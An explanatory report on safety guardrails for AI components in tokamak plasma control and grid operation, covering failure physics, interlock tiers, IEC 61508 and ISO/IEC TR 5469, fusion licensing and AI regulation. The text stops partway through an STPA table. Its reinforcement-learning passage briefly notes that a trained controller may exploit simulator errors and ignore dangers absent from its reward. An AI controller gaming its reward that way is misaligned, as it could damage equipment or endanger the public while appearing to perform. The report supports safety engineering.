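# Safety guardrails for AI in fusion control and power-grid operation, and how domain experts define them

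## How fusion devices and power grids are controlled, and what can go wrong

Operators keep fusion experiments and electricity grids within narrow physical limits by constantly measuring and correcting them, and computers already do most of the fast work. On fusion experiments, machine learning now forecasts instabilities and issues commands during live pulses, while on power grids it is mostly still being tested. A guardrail is any rule, check or mechanism that keeps an AI component's effect on the physical system within set limits. Which guardrails make sense depends on what the equipment does, what can break, and how quickly.

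### Inside a tokamak

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Most designs for power production use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron at roughly 150 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped vacuum vessel. The largest tokamak, ITER, is under construction in southern France. According to ITER's *FAQs*, it should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 to 600 seconds, with deuterium-tritium operation due to start in 2039. Researchers test AI control on much smaller machines, such as DIII-D in San Diego and TCV in Lausanne, whose pulses last seconds.

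Two magnetic fields confine the plasma. Large coils around the ring make one that runs the long way round it, and a strong electric current in the plasma makes the other. Together they form helical field lines, which keep the particles from drifting outwards. The central solenoid, a stack of coils in the hole of the ring, induces the plasma current much as one winding of a transformer induces a current in the other. Further ring-shaped coils shape the plasma and keep it away from the walls. ITER's *Magnets* lists eighteen coils for the main field, six for shaping, and a solenoid that should drive 15 million amperes through the plasma. Two small coils inside the vessel make fast corrections to the plasma's vertical position.

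The plasma current also heats the plasma, but a hotter plasma has less electrical resistance, so this heating weakens when more is needed. Schneider (2026), in *Physics and engineering of H&CD systems for magnetic fusion plasmas*, compares the three external heating systems planned for ITER. Neutral beams fire fast, uncharged atoms into the plasma to heat it and help drive its current. Electron cyclotron heating uses steerable mirrors to direct millimetre waves, a type of microwave, into the plasma. It deposits its energy in a small region, so it is suited to treating local instabilities. Ion cyclotron heating uses radio waves from an antenna. Valves and pellet injectors set the density by adding fuel. All of this equipment, including the coils, counts as actuators.

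The plasma control system connects sensors and actuators in a loop. Sensors measure magnetic fields, density and temperature, and software uses those measurements to reconstruct the plasma's position and shape. A controller compares the result with the target and computes new commands, which power supplies and valves carry out. On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak described in *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026), the main control cycle lasts one millisecond and produces a set of coil voltages.

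*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes three levels of algorithms in DIII-D's software. Low-level algorithms turn a requested coil current into an exact power-supply voltage. Mid-level algorithms process raw data and can reject a request for too much beam power. High-level algorithms pursue the goal of the experiment. This design copies the control room, where engineers own the hardware, physics operators run it, and experimentalists ask the operators for what they want. The machine-learning framework is at the high level, in the experimentalist's role, so its requests pass through software that can reject them. According to the paper, some DIII-D algorithms span more than one level, and nobody enforces the scheme.

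### How a plasma fails

A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement. It begins with a thermal quench, in which the plasma loses its heat. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) predicts that the temperature in ITER will fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in about a millisecond. The heat can melt the surfaces that face the plasma. A current quench follows, in which the plasma current collapses and induces currents in the surrounding metal, which push against the magnetic field with great force. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (Votta, Artola and colleagues, 2026) gives the tolerable duration of ITER's current quench as 50 to 150 milliseconds. A faster quench puts more induced force on the structure, and a slower one gives the plasma time to touch the wall and pass current into it.

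The current quench can also produce runaway electrons. The falling current creates a strong electric field around the ring, and some electrons gain energy from it faster than they lose it in collisions, until they travel at close to the speed of light. In ITER, a beam of these electrons could carry several million amperes, but the machine's designers want to keep it below 150,000. When the beam strikes the wall, it can melt and drill into a small area.

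ITER's defence is to fire frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma as soon as a disruption looks unavoidable. The fragments radiate the energy away over a large surface and raise the density, which holds back runaway electrons. ITER's *Disruption mitigation* compares the system, which ends the plasma, to a car's airbag. The injection may still not prevent a large runaway beam. In simulations by Votta and colleagues, the conditions for avoiding one are met in some non-nuclear plasmas but typically not in high-performance deuterium-tritium plasmas, where radioactive decay supplies extra fast electrons. They do present one deuterium-tritium scenario in which limiting the runaway current to a tolerable level is theoretically possible.

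In a vertical displacement event, the whole plasma moves up or down into the wall. Designers stretch the plasma vertically to improve performance, but the stretched shape is unstable. In *Praxist* (2026), which simulates a device similar to Britain's MAST-U, the plasma moves vertically out of control unless a controller keeps adjusting the coil voltages. Contact with the wall produces concentrated heat and strong forces. *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events* (2026) found ITER's new tungsten wall resilient to the heat in the cases it simulated. That has relaxed some requirements, but Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues (2025), in *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy*, still expect mitigation of heat loads to become mandatory above 11 million amperes.

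A tearing mode starts when magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and rejoin, forming closed loops, called islands, through which heat leaks outwards. An island does little direct harm to the machine, but it can grow until confinement fails. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, call the precursors of tearing modes the leading cause of disruptions, which explains why so much of the AI work focuses on them.

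In high-performance plasmas, pressure builds up at the edge until some of the plasma escapes in a burst called an edge-localized mode. The pulse usually continues, and the pressure builds up again. Each burst sends heat to the exhaust region of the vessel, and on a machine of ITER's size, repeated bursts would wear that region out. ITER will have 27 coils on the vessel wall to prevent these bursts.

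*Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER* (2024) describes disruptions as no serious problem on small and medium devices but potentially severe on ITER. Experimenters can therefore let an AI controller fail on today's machines and learn from it. But because mistakes on these machines do little harm, a good record there gives little evidence of how a reactor would fare after one.

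### Why the reaction cannot run away, and what remains dangerous

A fusion reaction needs extreme temperature and a continuous supply of fuel, and almost any fault cools the plasma. It is not a chain reaction like fission, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. A fission core also holds enough fuel for a long period of operation. ITER's *Nuclear safety* compares the more than a hundred tonnes of fuel in a fission reactor with the few grams in ITER's vessel. According to *Implementing the intrinsic safety of the fusion reactor*, from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), a fusion reaction stops in a fraction of a second if the gas supply fails.

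A fusion plasma's tendency to switch itself off protects people nearby much better than it protects the machine. The plasma may shut down by disrupting, which can melt the reactor wall.

Some hazards to people remain. Tritium is radioactive, and although only grams react at a time, ITER will keep a few kilograms on site. Neutrons from the reaction make the surrounding structure radioactive, so machines rather than people will have to do repairs inside the vessel. The magnets store 51 gigajoules, about the energy of twelve tonnes of TNT. If a coil loses its superconductivity, safety circuits must divert that energy into external resistors. ITER accepts that a failure of those circuits and their backups could damage the coils, but it sees no threat to the barrier that confines radioactive material. It also says that no accident scenario found so far would require measures to protect the surrounding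 population. If the project's own assessments are correct, the most likely harm from a bad command by an AI controller on ITER is damage that would be slow and expensive to repair.

### The transmission grid

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the local networks that serve customers. Its operators watch three quantities above all.

Line loading is the flow on a line divided by its rated capacity. A line carrying too much current heats up, expands and sags. If it touches a tree, protective equipment disconnects it. Operators can control the flow only indirectly, because electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. To reduce the load on a line, they change the output of power stations, switch other lines in or out, or, as a last resort, cut off customers.

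Voltage has to stay near its design value throughout the network. It drops when a heavily loaded area lacks local support from generators or other equipment, and in the worst case it collapses across a region. Voltage that is too high damages insulation.

A grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, reflects the balance between generation and demand across the whole interconnected system. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic controls raise output within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers, because generators would otherwise disconnect to protect themselves and make the shortage worse.

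Grid operators most fear a cascade, in which one line trips, its flow moves to neighbouring lines, and one of those overloads and trips in turn. To guard against this, they run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single element, a rule called the N-1 criterion. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 followed the typical pattern of a slow start and a rapid spread. For about an hour, northern Ohio lost one line after another, several of them to contact with trees, while a failed alarm system left local operators unaware of the danger. Once the overloads spread beyond the area, the rest of the cascade took less than ten minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. A grid failure harms the public directly, and a grid can't shut down harmlessly as a plasma can.

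### How much time there is

Most things that go wrong in a tokamak are over before a person can assess them. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal and at least several seconds to judge an unfamiliar situation.

| Event | Time available or taken | Room for a human decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical displacement | about 1 ms | none | *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* |
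| Thermal quench in ITER | 1 to 3 ms | none | Votta and colleagues |
| Edge burst, after a forecast | about 8 ms | none | Chen and colleagues |
| Pellet injection in ITER, after the trigger | about 17 ms | none | Jachmich and colleagues |
| Tearing mode, after a warning | about 200 ms | none | Chen and colleagues |
| Change in the plasma's overall equilibrium | about 1 s | at most a stop button | Chen and colleagues |
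| Short circuit on a power line | about 0.1 s | none | textbook value |
| Frequency drop after loss of a power station | seconds | none at first | textbook value |
| Overheating of an overloaded line | minutes | yes | textbook value |
| Preparation between ITER pulses | about 30 min | yes | Jachmich and colleagues |

The sources disagree about the top row. Chen and colleagues say vertical displacement takes microseconds, not milliseconds. The millisecond figure fits practice better. In *Praxist*, the simulated plasma becomes unstable at rates that match measurements on MAST-U, and the controllers act only every half a millisecond, which would be too slow for an event that took microseconds.

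On a tokamak, people use their judgement before the pulse, to choose the targets, limits and automatic responses, and afterwards, to study what happened. Grid operators can still intervene in many developing problems if they notice them.

Boozer (2021), in *Plasma steering to avoid disruptions in ITER and tokamak power plants*, argues that an orderly shutdown of ITER takes a long time compared with how far ahead anyone can foresee danger, and that control of the plasma is hard to regain once lost. If this is right, a guardrail on ITER cannot simply end the pulse whenever the AI component goes wrong. A slow shutdown passes through risky conditions of its own, and the fast alternative is to cause a disruption deliberately.

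### Three jobs for an AI component

An AI component can advise, predict or command. An adviser proposes something that a person accepts or rejects, such as a switching action on the grid or a plan for the next pulse. *AI-accelerated fusion* (Rea, 2026) describes work close to this on TCV, where researchers computed in advance how to bring the plasma current down without a disruption, ran the plan, and updated their model with the new data between attempts. They had time to inspect each plan before running it.

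A predictor estimates what will happen but does not act on the estimate. Rea reports that a model on DIII-D computes the probability of an impending disruption, and identifies the measurements that contribute most to it, in under 200 microseconds. In one experiment, conventional software started a fast shutdown when that probability passed a preset threshold. The model issued no commands, but its output determined when the plasma ended, so a false alarm would have had the same effect as a wrong command.

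A commander sets the actuators itself, cycle after cycle. Nobody can review its individual decisions in time, and the guardrails have to be automatic.

Many of the systems that issue commands are built with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step *t* the controller receives measurements of the system, chooses an action, and gets a numerical reward *r*ₜ, for instance a high value when the plasma is close to its target shape. Training adjusts the controller to maximise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Because early attempts are mostly bad, the trials usually take place in a simulator. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) describes a controller for DIII-D that researchers refined in simulation before letting it adjust the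 real machine's actuators to avoid tearing modes. A controller trained this way may exploit or inherit errors in the simulator. It also optimises the reward as written, so a danger that the reward leaves out has no influence on what it learns.

### Three layers of protection

Large fusion facilities have protection systems in addition to the controller. *An Overview of the ITER Interlock and Safety Systems* (Scibile, Journeaux and colleagues, presented in 2009) divides ITER's instrumentation into separate tiers for control, interlock and safety. The control system runs the plant and keeps it away from dangerous conditions in normal operation. The interlock system protects the machine from damage by its stored energy, its industrial equipment and the plasma. The safety system protects people and the environment, chiefly by confining radioactive material and limiting radiation exposure. An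 AI component that steers the plasma belongs to the control tier.

Each plant system at ITER also has its own local protection, which keeps it within its safe level whatever external demand it receives. The central systems exist because several plant systems can be dangerous in combination even when each is within its own limits.

For AI, the separation between tiers matters more than their number. ITER's *Architecture* states that the interlock and safety systems act independently of the control system. A faulty controller should therefore be unable to switch off the protection against its own faults. The sensors are less completely separated. In the 2009 design, the safety system always has dedicated signals, but the interlocks have them only in some cases, depending on how reliable the function has to be. Where an interlock shares a sensor with the controller, one bad reading could cause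 both to respond wrongly.

The interlock hardware is deliberately simple. Brans (2020), in *Advancing the ITER interlock system*, describes three types. Industrial controllers that fail into a known safe state handle functions that have 100 milliseconds to a second to respond. Faster programmable chips handle plasma events, and direct wiring handles the emergency discharge of the magnets. Operators see what the central interlock has done and may override it with corrective actions.

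Simple protection systems can also make errors. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports an example from work on a new magnetic controller for TCV. When the plasma current deviated from its target, the machine protection system wrongly classified the deviation as a disruption and intervened, and the intervention disrupted the plasma.

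## Which safety rules apply to an AI component

Most rules that govern an AI component in a fusion device or a grid control room don't mention AI. They apply to a function, such as stopping a machine before it hurts someone, regardless of the technology that performs it. An engineer therefore has to establish whether a failure of that function could hurt people. If it could, functional-safety standards and licence conditions apply. If it could only damage the machine or interrupt its output, for example by melting a wall and causing the loss of a year of experiments, the owner largely decides how much protection to pay for.

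Which safety rules apply to an AI component depends more on how people use the model than on the model itself. A neural network that estimates the probability of a disruption is a laboratory instrument when a physicist reads its output after the pulse, but it performs a protective function when engineers connect it to the system that fires frozen pellets into the plasma.

One workable procedure is to assume that the component produces its worst possible output at the worst moment, and to trace the consequences first with every interlock working, then with the most relevant one failed. Engineers should also search the plant's safety analysis for hidden assumptions. For example, if the analysts assumed that an AI controller limits disruptions to a few a year when they calculated the public's radiation dose, then public safety depends on that controller, even if the plant's documents place it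 in the control tier.

The EU's AI law and guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA both count harm to property as a safety matter, so they may apply even to a component that could damage equipment but not hurt people.

### Failure rates in IEC 61508

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition, such as a switch closing a valve when the pressure rises too far. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and several industries have their own versions of it. For each hazard, engineers estimate how often it would cause an accident without protection and decide how often they could tolerate that accident. They then use one or more safety functions to reduce the accident rate to the tolerable level. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how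 often it may fail dangerously.

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: probability of failure each time | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. SIL 3 in continuous use therefore means at least 10⁻⁸ but fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or roughly one every 1,100 to 11,000 years of operation.

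Only dangerous failures count towards these figures. In most factories, a false alarm that stops the line is a nuisance, and the standard lets the owner decide how to handle it. On a large tokamak, a false alarm can itself do damage, so the engineers need a separate limit for false alarms.

A controller can affect the SIL required of the protection around it without being a safety function itself. In an invented example, an ordinary controller pushes a machine towards a dangerous state once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate the resulting accident once in 5,000 years. The interlock can then fail on at most one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. If a learned controller makes the same mistake once a year, the interlock can fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which is SIL 3. That makes the protection harder to build, even if the learned controller performs better in normal operation.

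IEC 61508 also bars engineers from claiming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, about one failure in eleven years, for a controller they have not designated as safety-related. They must also keep that controller independent of the protection system. An AI controller that meets these conditions can avoid the standard's stricter requirements, but its developers then can't use its good record to argue for a weaker interlock.

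The standard is binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, though owners can also choose to adopt its method. ITER's engineers grade interlock functions on their own scale, modelled on the SILs.

### Why learned software fits the standard badly

Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but software doesn't wear out. If it contains an error, it fails every time the triggering conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore recommends methods of specification, design, coding and testing, with a strength that depends on the SIL, instead of requiring programmers to calculate a failure rate for their code. The idea is that a reviewer can trace each requirement from the specification through the design and particular lines of code to a test.

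A neural network breaks that chain because no group of its weights corresponds to a requirement, and part of its specification exists only as training data. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised, is of little use to a reviewer because a single input runs through almost all of the network's arithmetic. Retraining can change the response to every input, so reviewers must reopen the assessment. Testing alone is not enough either, because demonstrating a SIL 3 failure rate would take far more failure-free hours than any experimental programme could accumulate.

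A neural network can easily meet some of the standard's requirements. Once its developers freeze the weights, it normally gives the same output for the same input, in a predictable time and with a fixed amount of memory. The code that runs it can be short and conventional. But nobody can establish by the listed methods whether it has learned the right function across the whole operating domain. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only for fault correction, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards.

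*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional-safety standards apply to it. In Class I, developers can apply the standards as they are. In Class II, they can't fully do so, but they can identify additional methods that achieve the required properties. In Class III, nobody has identified such methods. A small decision tree that a person can read through might belong to Class I, and a large network whose behaviour nobody can bound belongs to Class III.

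The report also grades how close the AI is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can decide automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but doesn't decide, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | A tool used only while developing the safety-related system, with or without automated decisions in the function it helps to develop |
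| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The controller in the hypothetical case belongs to level C because it changes how often the interlock has to act. A designer can often move a component from A1 to C by assigning the protective decision to a simpler device, which usually strengthens the safety argument more than improving the network does.

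TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have drafted a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and worked examples. Because it is a technical specification, an assessor could check a product against its requirements. Like IEC 61508, it would be compulsory only where a law or contract requires it.

### How fusion law treats the controller

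The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered regulating fusion machines under its framework for fission plants, its framework for radioactive materials, or a mixture of the two. In 2023 it chose the materials framework, which also covers industrial irradiators and portable gauges. In February 2026 it published the proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). The rule defines fusion machines as a subset of particle accelerators and licenses the possession, use and production of radioactive material associated with them. In *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026), the law firm Orrick interprets the rule as focused on those materials rather than on the machine as a complex engineered system.

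The choice is based on the reaction's tendency to stop by itself and on two claims about the designs now under development. The first is that the structures need no active cooling after a shutdown to keep radioactive material confined. The second is that a credible accident should give a person off site a low dose, for example less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts, or about four years of natural background radiation). An applicant with more than set quantities of unsealed radioactive material must either show that the dose off site would not exceed 1 rem or submit an emergency plan.

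Under the NRC's proposal, an application would contain six things:

- a general description of the machine
- a summary of operating and emergency procedures related to radiation safety
- the structure of the radiation safety organisation
- the training programme
- the inspection and maintenance programmes
- the method for keeping an inventory of radioactive material

The summary of procedures must describe all interlocks used for radiation protection, along with access controls, shielding and monitors. Nothing on the list concerns plasma control software or AI. An applicant whose design doesn't fit the list may instead describe the differences and explain how the machine can operate safely. The NRC can also ask for more information about any application and attach conditions to a licence, so a reviewer worried about an AI controller could pursue the concern.

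The physical argument works well for a controller that stops, but less well for one that keeps running and issues bad commands. Repeated disruptions could damage the vessel that holds tritium and radioactive dust, and an applicant would have to account for that in the dose calculation. The controller has no role in protecting the public if the calculation shows an acceptable dose even after the worst disruption. But if the calculation relies on the controller to prevent that disruption, the controller becomes a safety matter, and the applicant will probably have to defend it as one.

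The rule was still a proposal in late 2026. In its March report to Congress, the NRC (2026) promised to complete it by December 2027 and expected a further rule on certifying mass-produced designs in 2028. Licensing has gone ahead anyway because the states do most of it. Forty "Agreement States" have taken over responsibility for about 90 per cent of the country's licensed nuclear materials, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Tennessee brought in its own fusion rule on 9 June 2026. It issued the first licence under that rule to Type One Energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026).

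New Mexico followed in November with a licence for Pacific Fusion, whose pulsed machine works differently from a tokamak. The licence allows the company to possess and use tritium, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026). A developer with an AI controller should therefore start with the state regulator rather than wait for the federal rule.

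In Britain, section 156 of the *Energy Act 2023* (2023) similarly exempts a "fusion energy facility" from the nuclear site licence that a fission plant needs. The term covers a site for producing electricity or heat by fusion that is not also used for a nuclear reactor. The government had concluded that the worst hazard from fusion was about as large as those of other major industries. *The future for fusion*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, or their devolved equivalents, regulate these sites instead of the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

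The exemption doesn't mention AI and sets no technical requirements. The general duty in British law to reduce risks to people so far as is reasonably practicable applies instead, and the Health and Safety Executive treats IEC 61508 as a source of good practice. A developer may depart from the standard but must be ready to justify doing so. France, by contrast, licensed ITER as a basic nuclear installation, the legal category that also contains its fission plants. Quite different reviewers could therefore assess the same plasma controller in Tennessee, Oxfordshire and Provence.

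### The EU AI Act and electricity supply

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the only binding law among these that is about AI. Under point 2 of its Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Which rules apply depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Recital 55, part of the explanatory preamble, describes it more narrowly for infrastructure, as a system that directly protects physical integrity, health or property but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are fire-alarm control in data centres and water-pressure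 monitoring.

The two descriptions conflict for a controller that continuously regulates voltage. The grid cannot function without it, so it would fall outside the recital's description, but it would meet the one in Article 3 because its failure could endanger people and property. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a cautious developer would assume that such a controller is high-risk.

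The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document it, make it log events automatically, and design it for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems under the infrastructure entry, the provider can assess compliance itself, without an outside body. The grid company that uses the system has to keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

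A system listed in Annex III can be classed as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The provider has to document that judgement. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers controllers on experimental tokamaks in the EU. The exemption would not cover a fusion plant that sold electricity, and point 2 of Annex III could apply to that plant's AI components.

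### Grid reliability standards

In North America, the rules for operating the transmission grid have legal force. After the 2003 blackout, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and a company that breaks one in the United States can be fined more than a million dollars a day. Most Canadian provinces enforce them too. In the EU, Regulation 2017/1485 similarly requires transmission operators to meet the N-1 criterion.

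The NERC standards assign duties to organisations by role and have no separate rules for AI. A transmission operator has to keep the system within its limits and assess the system's condition at least every 30 minutes, whatever software it uses. People in real-time operating positions have to hold NERC certification, so an AI tool can't fill one of those positions. A company may use an AI tool to help with an assessment, but it can't transfer responsibility to the tool or the vendor.

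NERC's cybersecurity standards cover some AI tools, because they apply to any programmable device whose loss, failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Software that sends switching commands would very likely meet this test, while a planning study for next week would not. A real-time advisory tool is harder to classify, because it depends on whether operators could manage for 15 minutes without the tool or with a wrong answer from it. If a device meets the test, the company must control access to it, manage changes to it and plan for its recovery. These duties make it harder to retrain the AI frequently or connect it to an outside cloud service.

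NERC's committees have also published white papers on AI in system operations. These are only advisory, so North America's enforceable rules contain nothing specific on how to validate a learned model.

### The CISA guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including those in power stations and control rooms. The guidance is voluntary, but it addresses the practical problem of adding AI to these systems more directly than any of the laws do.

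CISA and its partners recommend that owners check, before installing AI, whether an established technology would meet the need. They treat predictive machine learning as typical of the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and language models as typical of business systems. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They want owners to set thresholds at which control reverts to a non-AI system, and to update existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail. They also advise owners to secure the right to switch off AI features that a vendor has built into its equipment.

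The agencies say that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. They also say it is still unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for this use.

CISA's advice to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is difficult to apply to fusion. The advice is based partly on the risk that problems can escalate before operators notice, and in a tokamak they nearly always will. The guidance suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points at which a person can step in, but during a pulse automatic equipment would have to respond to them instead.

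### Which rules bind, and which mention AI

| Rule | Binding in late 2026? | Mentions AI? | What brings a component under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract invokes it | Barely (2010 edition) | It performs a safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Yes, throughout | It is in or near a safety function |
| NRC fusion rule | No, still a proposal | Not in the list of application contents | The machine uses or produces radioactive material |
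| *Energy Act 2023*, section 156 | Yes | No | The site produces electricity or heat by fusion |
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | In force, but duties start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, throughout | It is a safety component in electricity supply |
| NERC standards | Yes | Not singled out | A grid company uses it for a regulated task |
| CISA guidance | No | Yes, throughout | It works in or with operational technology |

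In late 2026, no rule in the table that was binding on operators of plasma or grid controllers specified what they should do about AI. Binding rules constrain the AI component indirectly, through requirements on radiation dose, grid limits or workplace risk.

### Three components classified

The first example is a disruption predictor that triggers pellet injection on a large tokamak. It protects the machine, so on an experimental device the owner sets the target. If the safety analysis relies on the injection to keep the vessel intact and the tritium inside, the predictor would be part of a safety function, at usage level A1, and would need a SIL.

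A good predictor could still fall far short of SIL 1. If the machine disrupts 20 times a year and the predictor misses one disruption in 20, the function fails about once a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is more than ten times the SIL 1 limit. A better design would base the safety claim on the strength of the vessel, or on a simple fixed-threshold trigger, and use the predictor to give earlier warning. The predictor's false alarms would still need a limit, because each one fires the injector.

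If a plasma-shape controller fails, the plasma may hit the wall. As long as the dose calculation allows for the worst such event, nobody's safety depends on the controller, and it belongs to the control tier at usage level C. Its developers don't need to give it a SIL, but they do need to show that it can't disable the interlocks or give them false data, including through a shared sensor, and to count how often it would require them to act.

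In the United States, the licence application would cover the controller mainly in the description of the machine and the dose calculation. In Britain, the operator would have to include it in the assessment of workplace risks. The EU AI Act's research exemption probably covers a controller used on an experiment, but the conflict between Article 3 and the recital would leave its status on a commercial plant unclear. In every case, the owner has a financial reason to do more than the law requires, because radiation law does little to protect a reactor wall.

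The grid advisory tool could contribute to a cascade if an operator follows a bad switching suggestion, though it looks the least dangerous of the three because it only advises. In North America, the certified operator and the company remain responsible for the decision, and the 15-minute test determines whether the cybersecurity standards cover the tool. In the EU, a tool that warns of dangerous overloads is probably a safety component, but there is a good argument that one that only looks for cheaper ways to run the network is not.

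Classifying an AI tool as advisory protects people only if operators can tell bad suggestions from good ones in the time available. If operators accept nearly every suggestion during a busy hour, the tool is in effect issuing commands, and the company should classify it as a tool that does. For advisory systems, CISA recommends passing suggestions through the existing change-approval process and training staff to check them against other instruments. A grid company can test whether this works by inserting wrong suggestions during simulator training and counting how many the operators reject.

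## How experts turn hazards into numerical limits

Specialists have to specify how dense a plasma may become and how much current a coil may carry, because none of the rules above include those numbers. Software needs them because it can enforce an instruction such as "don't damage the wall" only when the instruction is expressed as operating limits, which are numerical bounds on measured or estimated quantities.

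### From a hazard to a number

One example is the limit on plasma density, because too much gas can cause a disruption that melts part of the wall. Giacomin, Pau and colleagues (2022) describe how this happens in *First-principles density limit scaling in tokamaks based on edge turbulent transport*. As the density rises, the edge of the plasma cools and its particles collide more often. Turbulence then carries more heat outwards, which cools the edge further, until the pressure gradient there collapses. A dense, brightly radiating region called a MARFE forms, the current channel narrows, and magnetic instabilities grow until the plasma disrupts.

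Next, the specialists need a quantity they can measure in time to act. No instrument measures closeness to collapse, so operators usually rely on the line-averaged density, which an interferometer measures by passing a laser beam through the plasma. They then choose a threshold, the density at which they expect harm, and a margin, how far below that threshold they stay.

The last step is to set the required response time. The sensor, the software, the actuator and the plasma itself must all react before the quantity moves from the permitted value to the harmful one. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, a simulation study of the EAST tokamak, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) note that coil currents change within milliseconds, while density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve. ITER's machine-protection functions must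 respond within milliseconds, and sometimes microseconds, according to García Siguero (2022) in *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture*.

If the response is too slow, engineers can install a faster actuator, widen the margin, or monitor a quantity that changes earlier in the sequence, such as the edge temperature. A mistake at any step undermines the limit. For example, an accurate threshold does little good if it applies to the wrong quantity.

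### Drawing the knowledge out of specialists

Experts mention much of what they know about failures only when asked the right question, and engineers have developed several methods for asking it.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came out of the chemical industry, a chairperson takes a team through the design piece by piece. The team combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. For "more density", one specialist might mention a valve that sticks open, another a sensor that reads low, and a third a wall that releases gas absorbed in earlier pulses.

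In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list every way each component can fail and trace the consequences. A gas injector, for example, can fail to open when the plasma is disrupting, or open when nothing is wrong and cause a disruption. Cadwallader (2013) applied the method to a candidate for ITER's disruption mitigation system in *Preliminary Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of the US Massive Gas Injection*. ITER later chose frozen pellets instead of gas. *RAMI analysis of the ITER CIS* includes a failure mode analysis of ITER's central interlock system, along with estimates of its reliability and availability.

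FMEA is less suited to accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a newer method based on a broader model of how accidents happen. The analysts draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. For each command they then look for four kinds of error. Applied to a density controller's command to add gas, the result might look like this:

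| Error | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The plasma becomes so thin that a neutral beam passes through it and heats the far wall |
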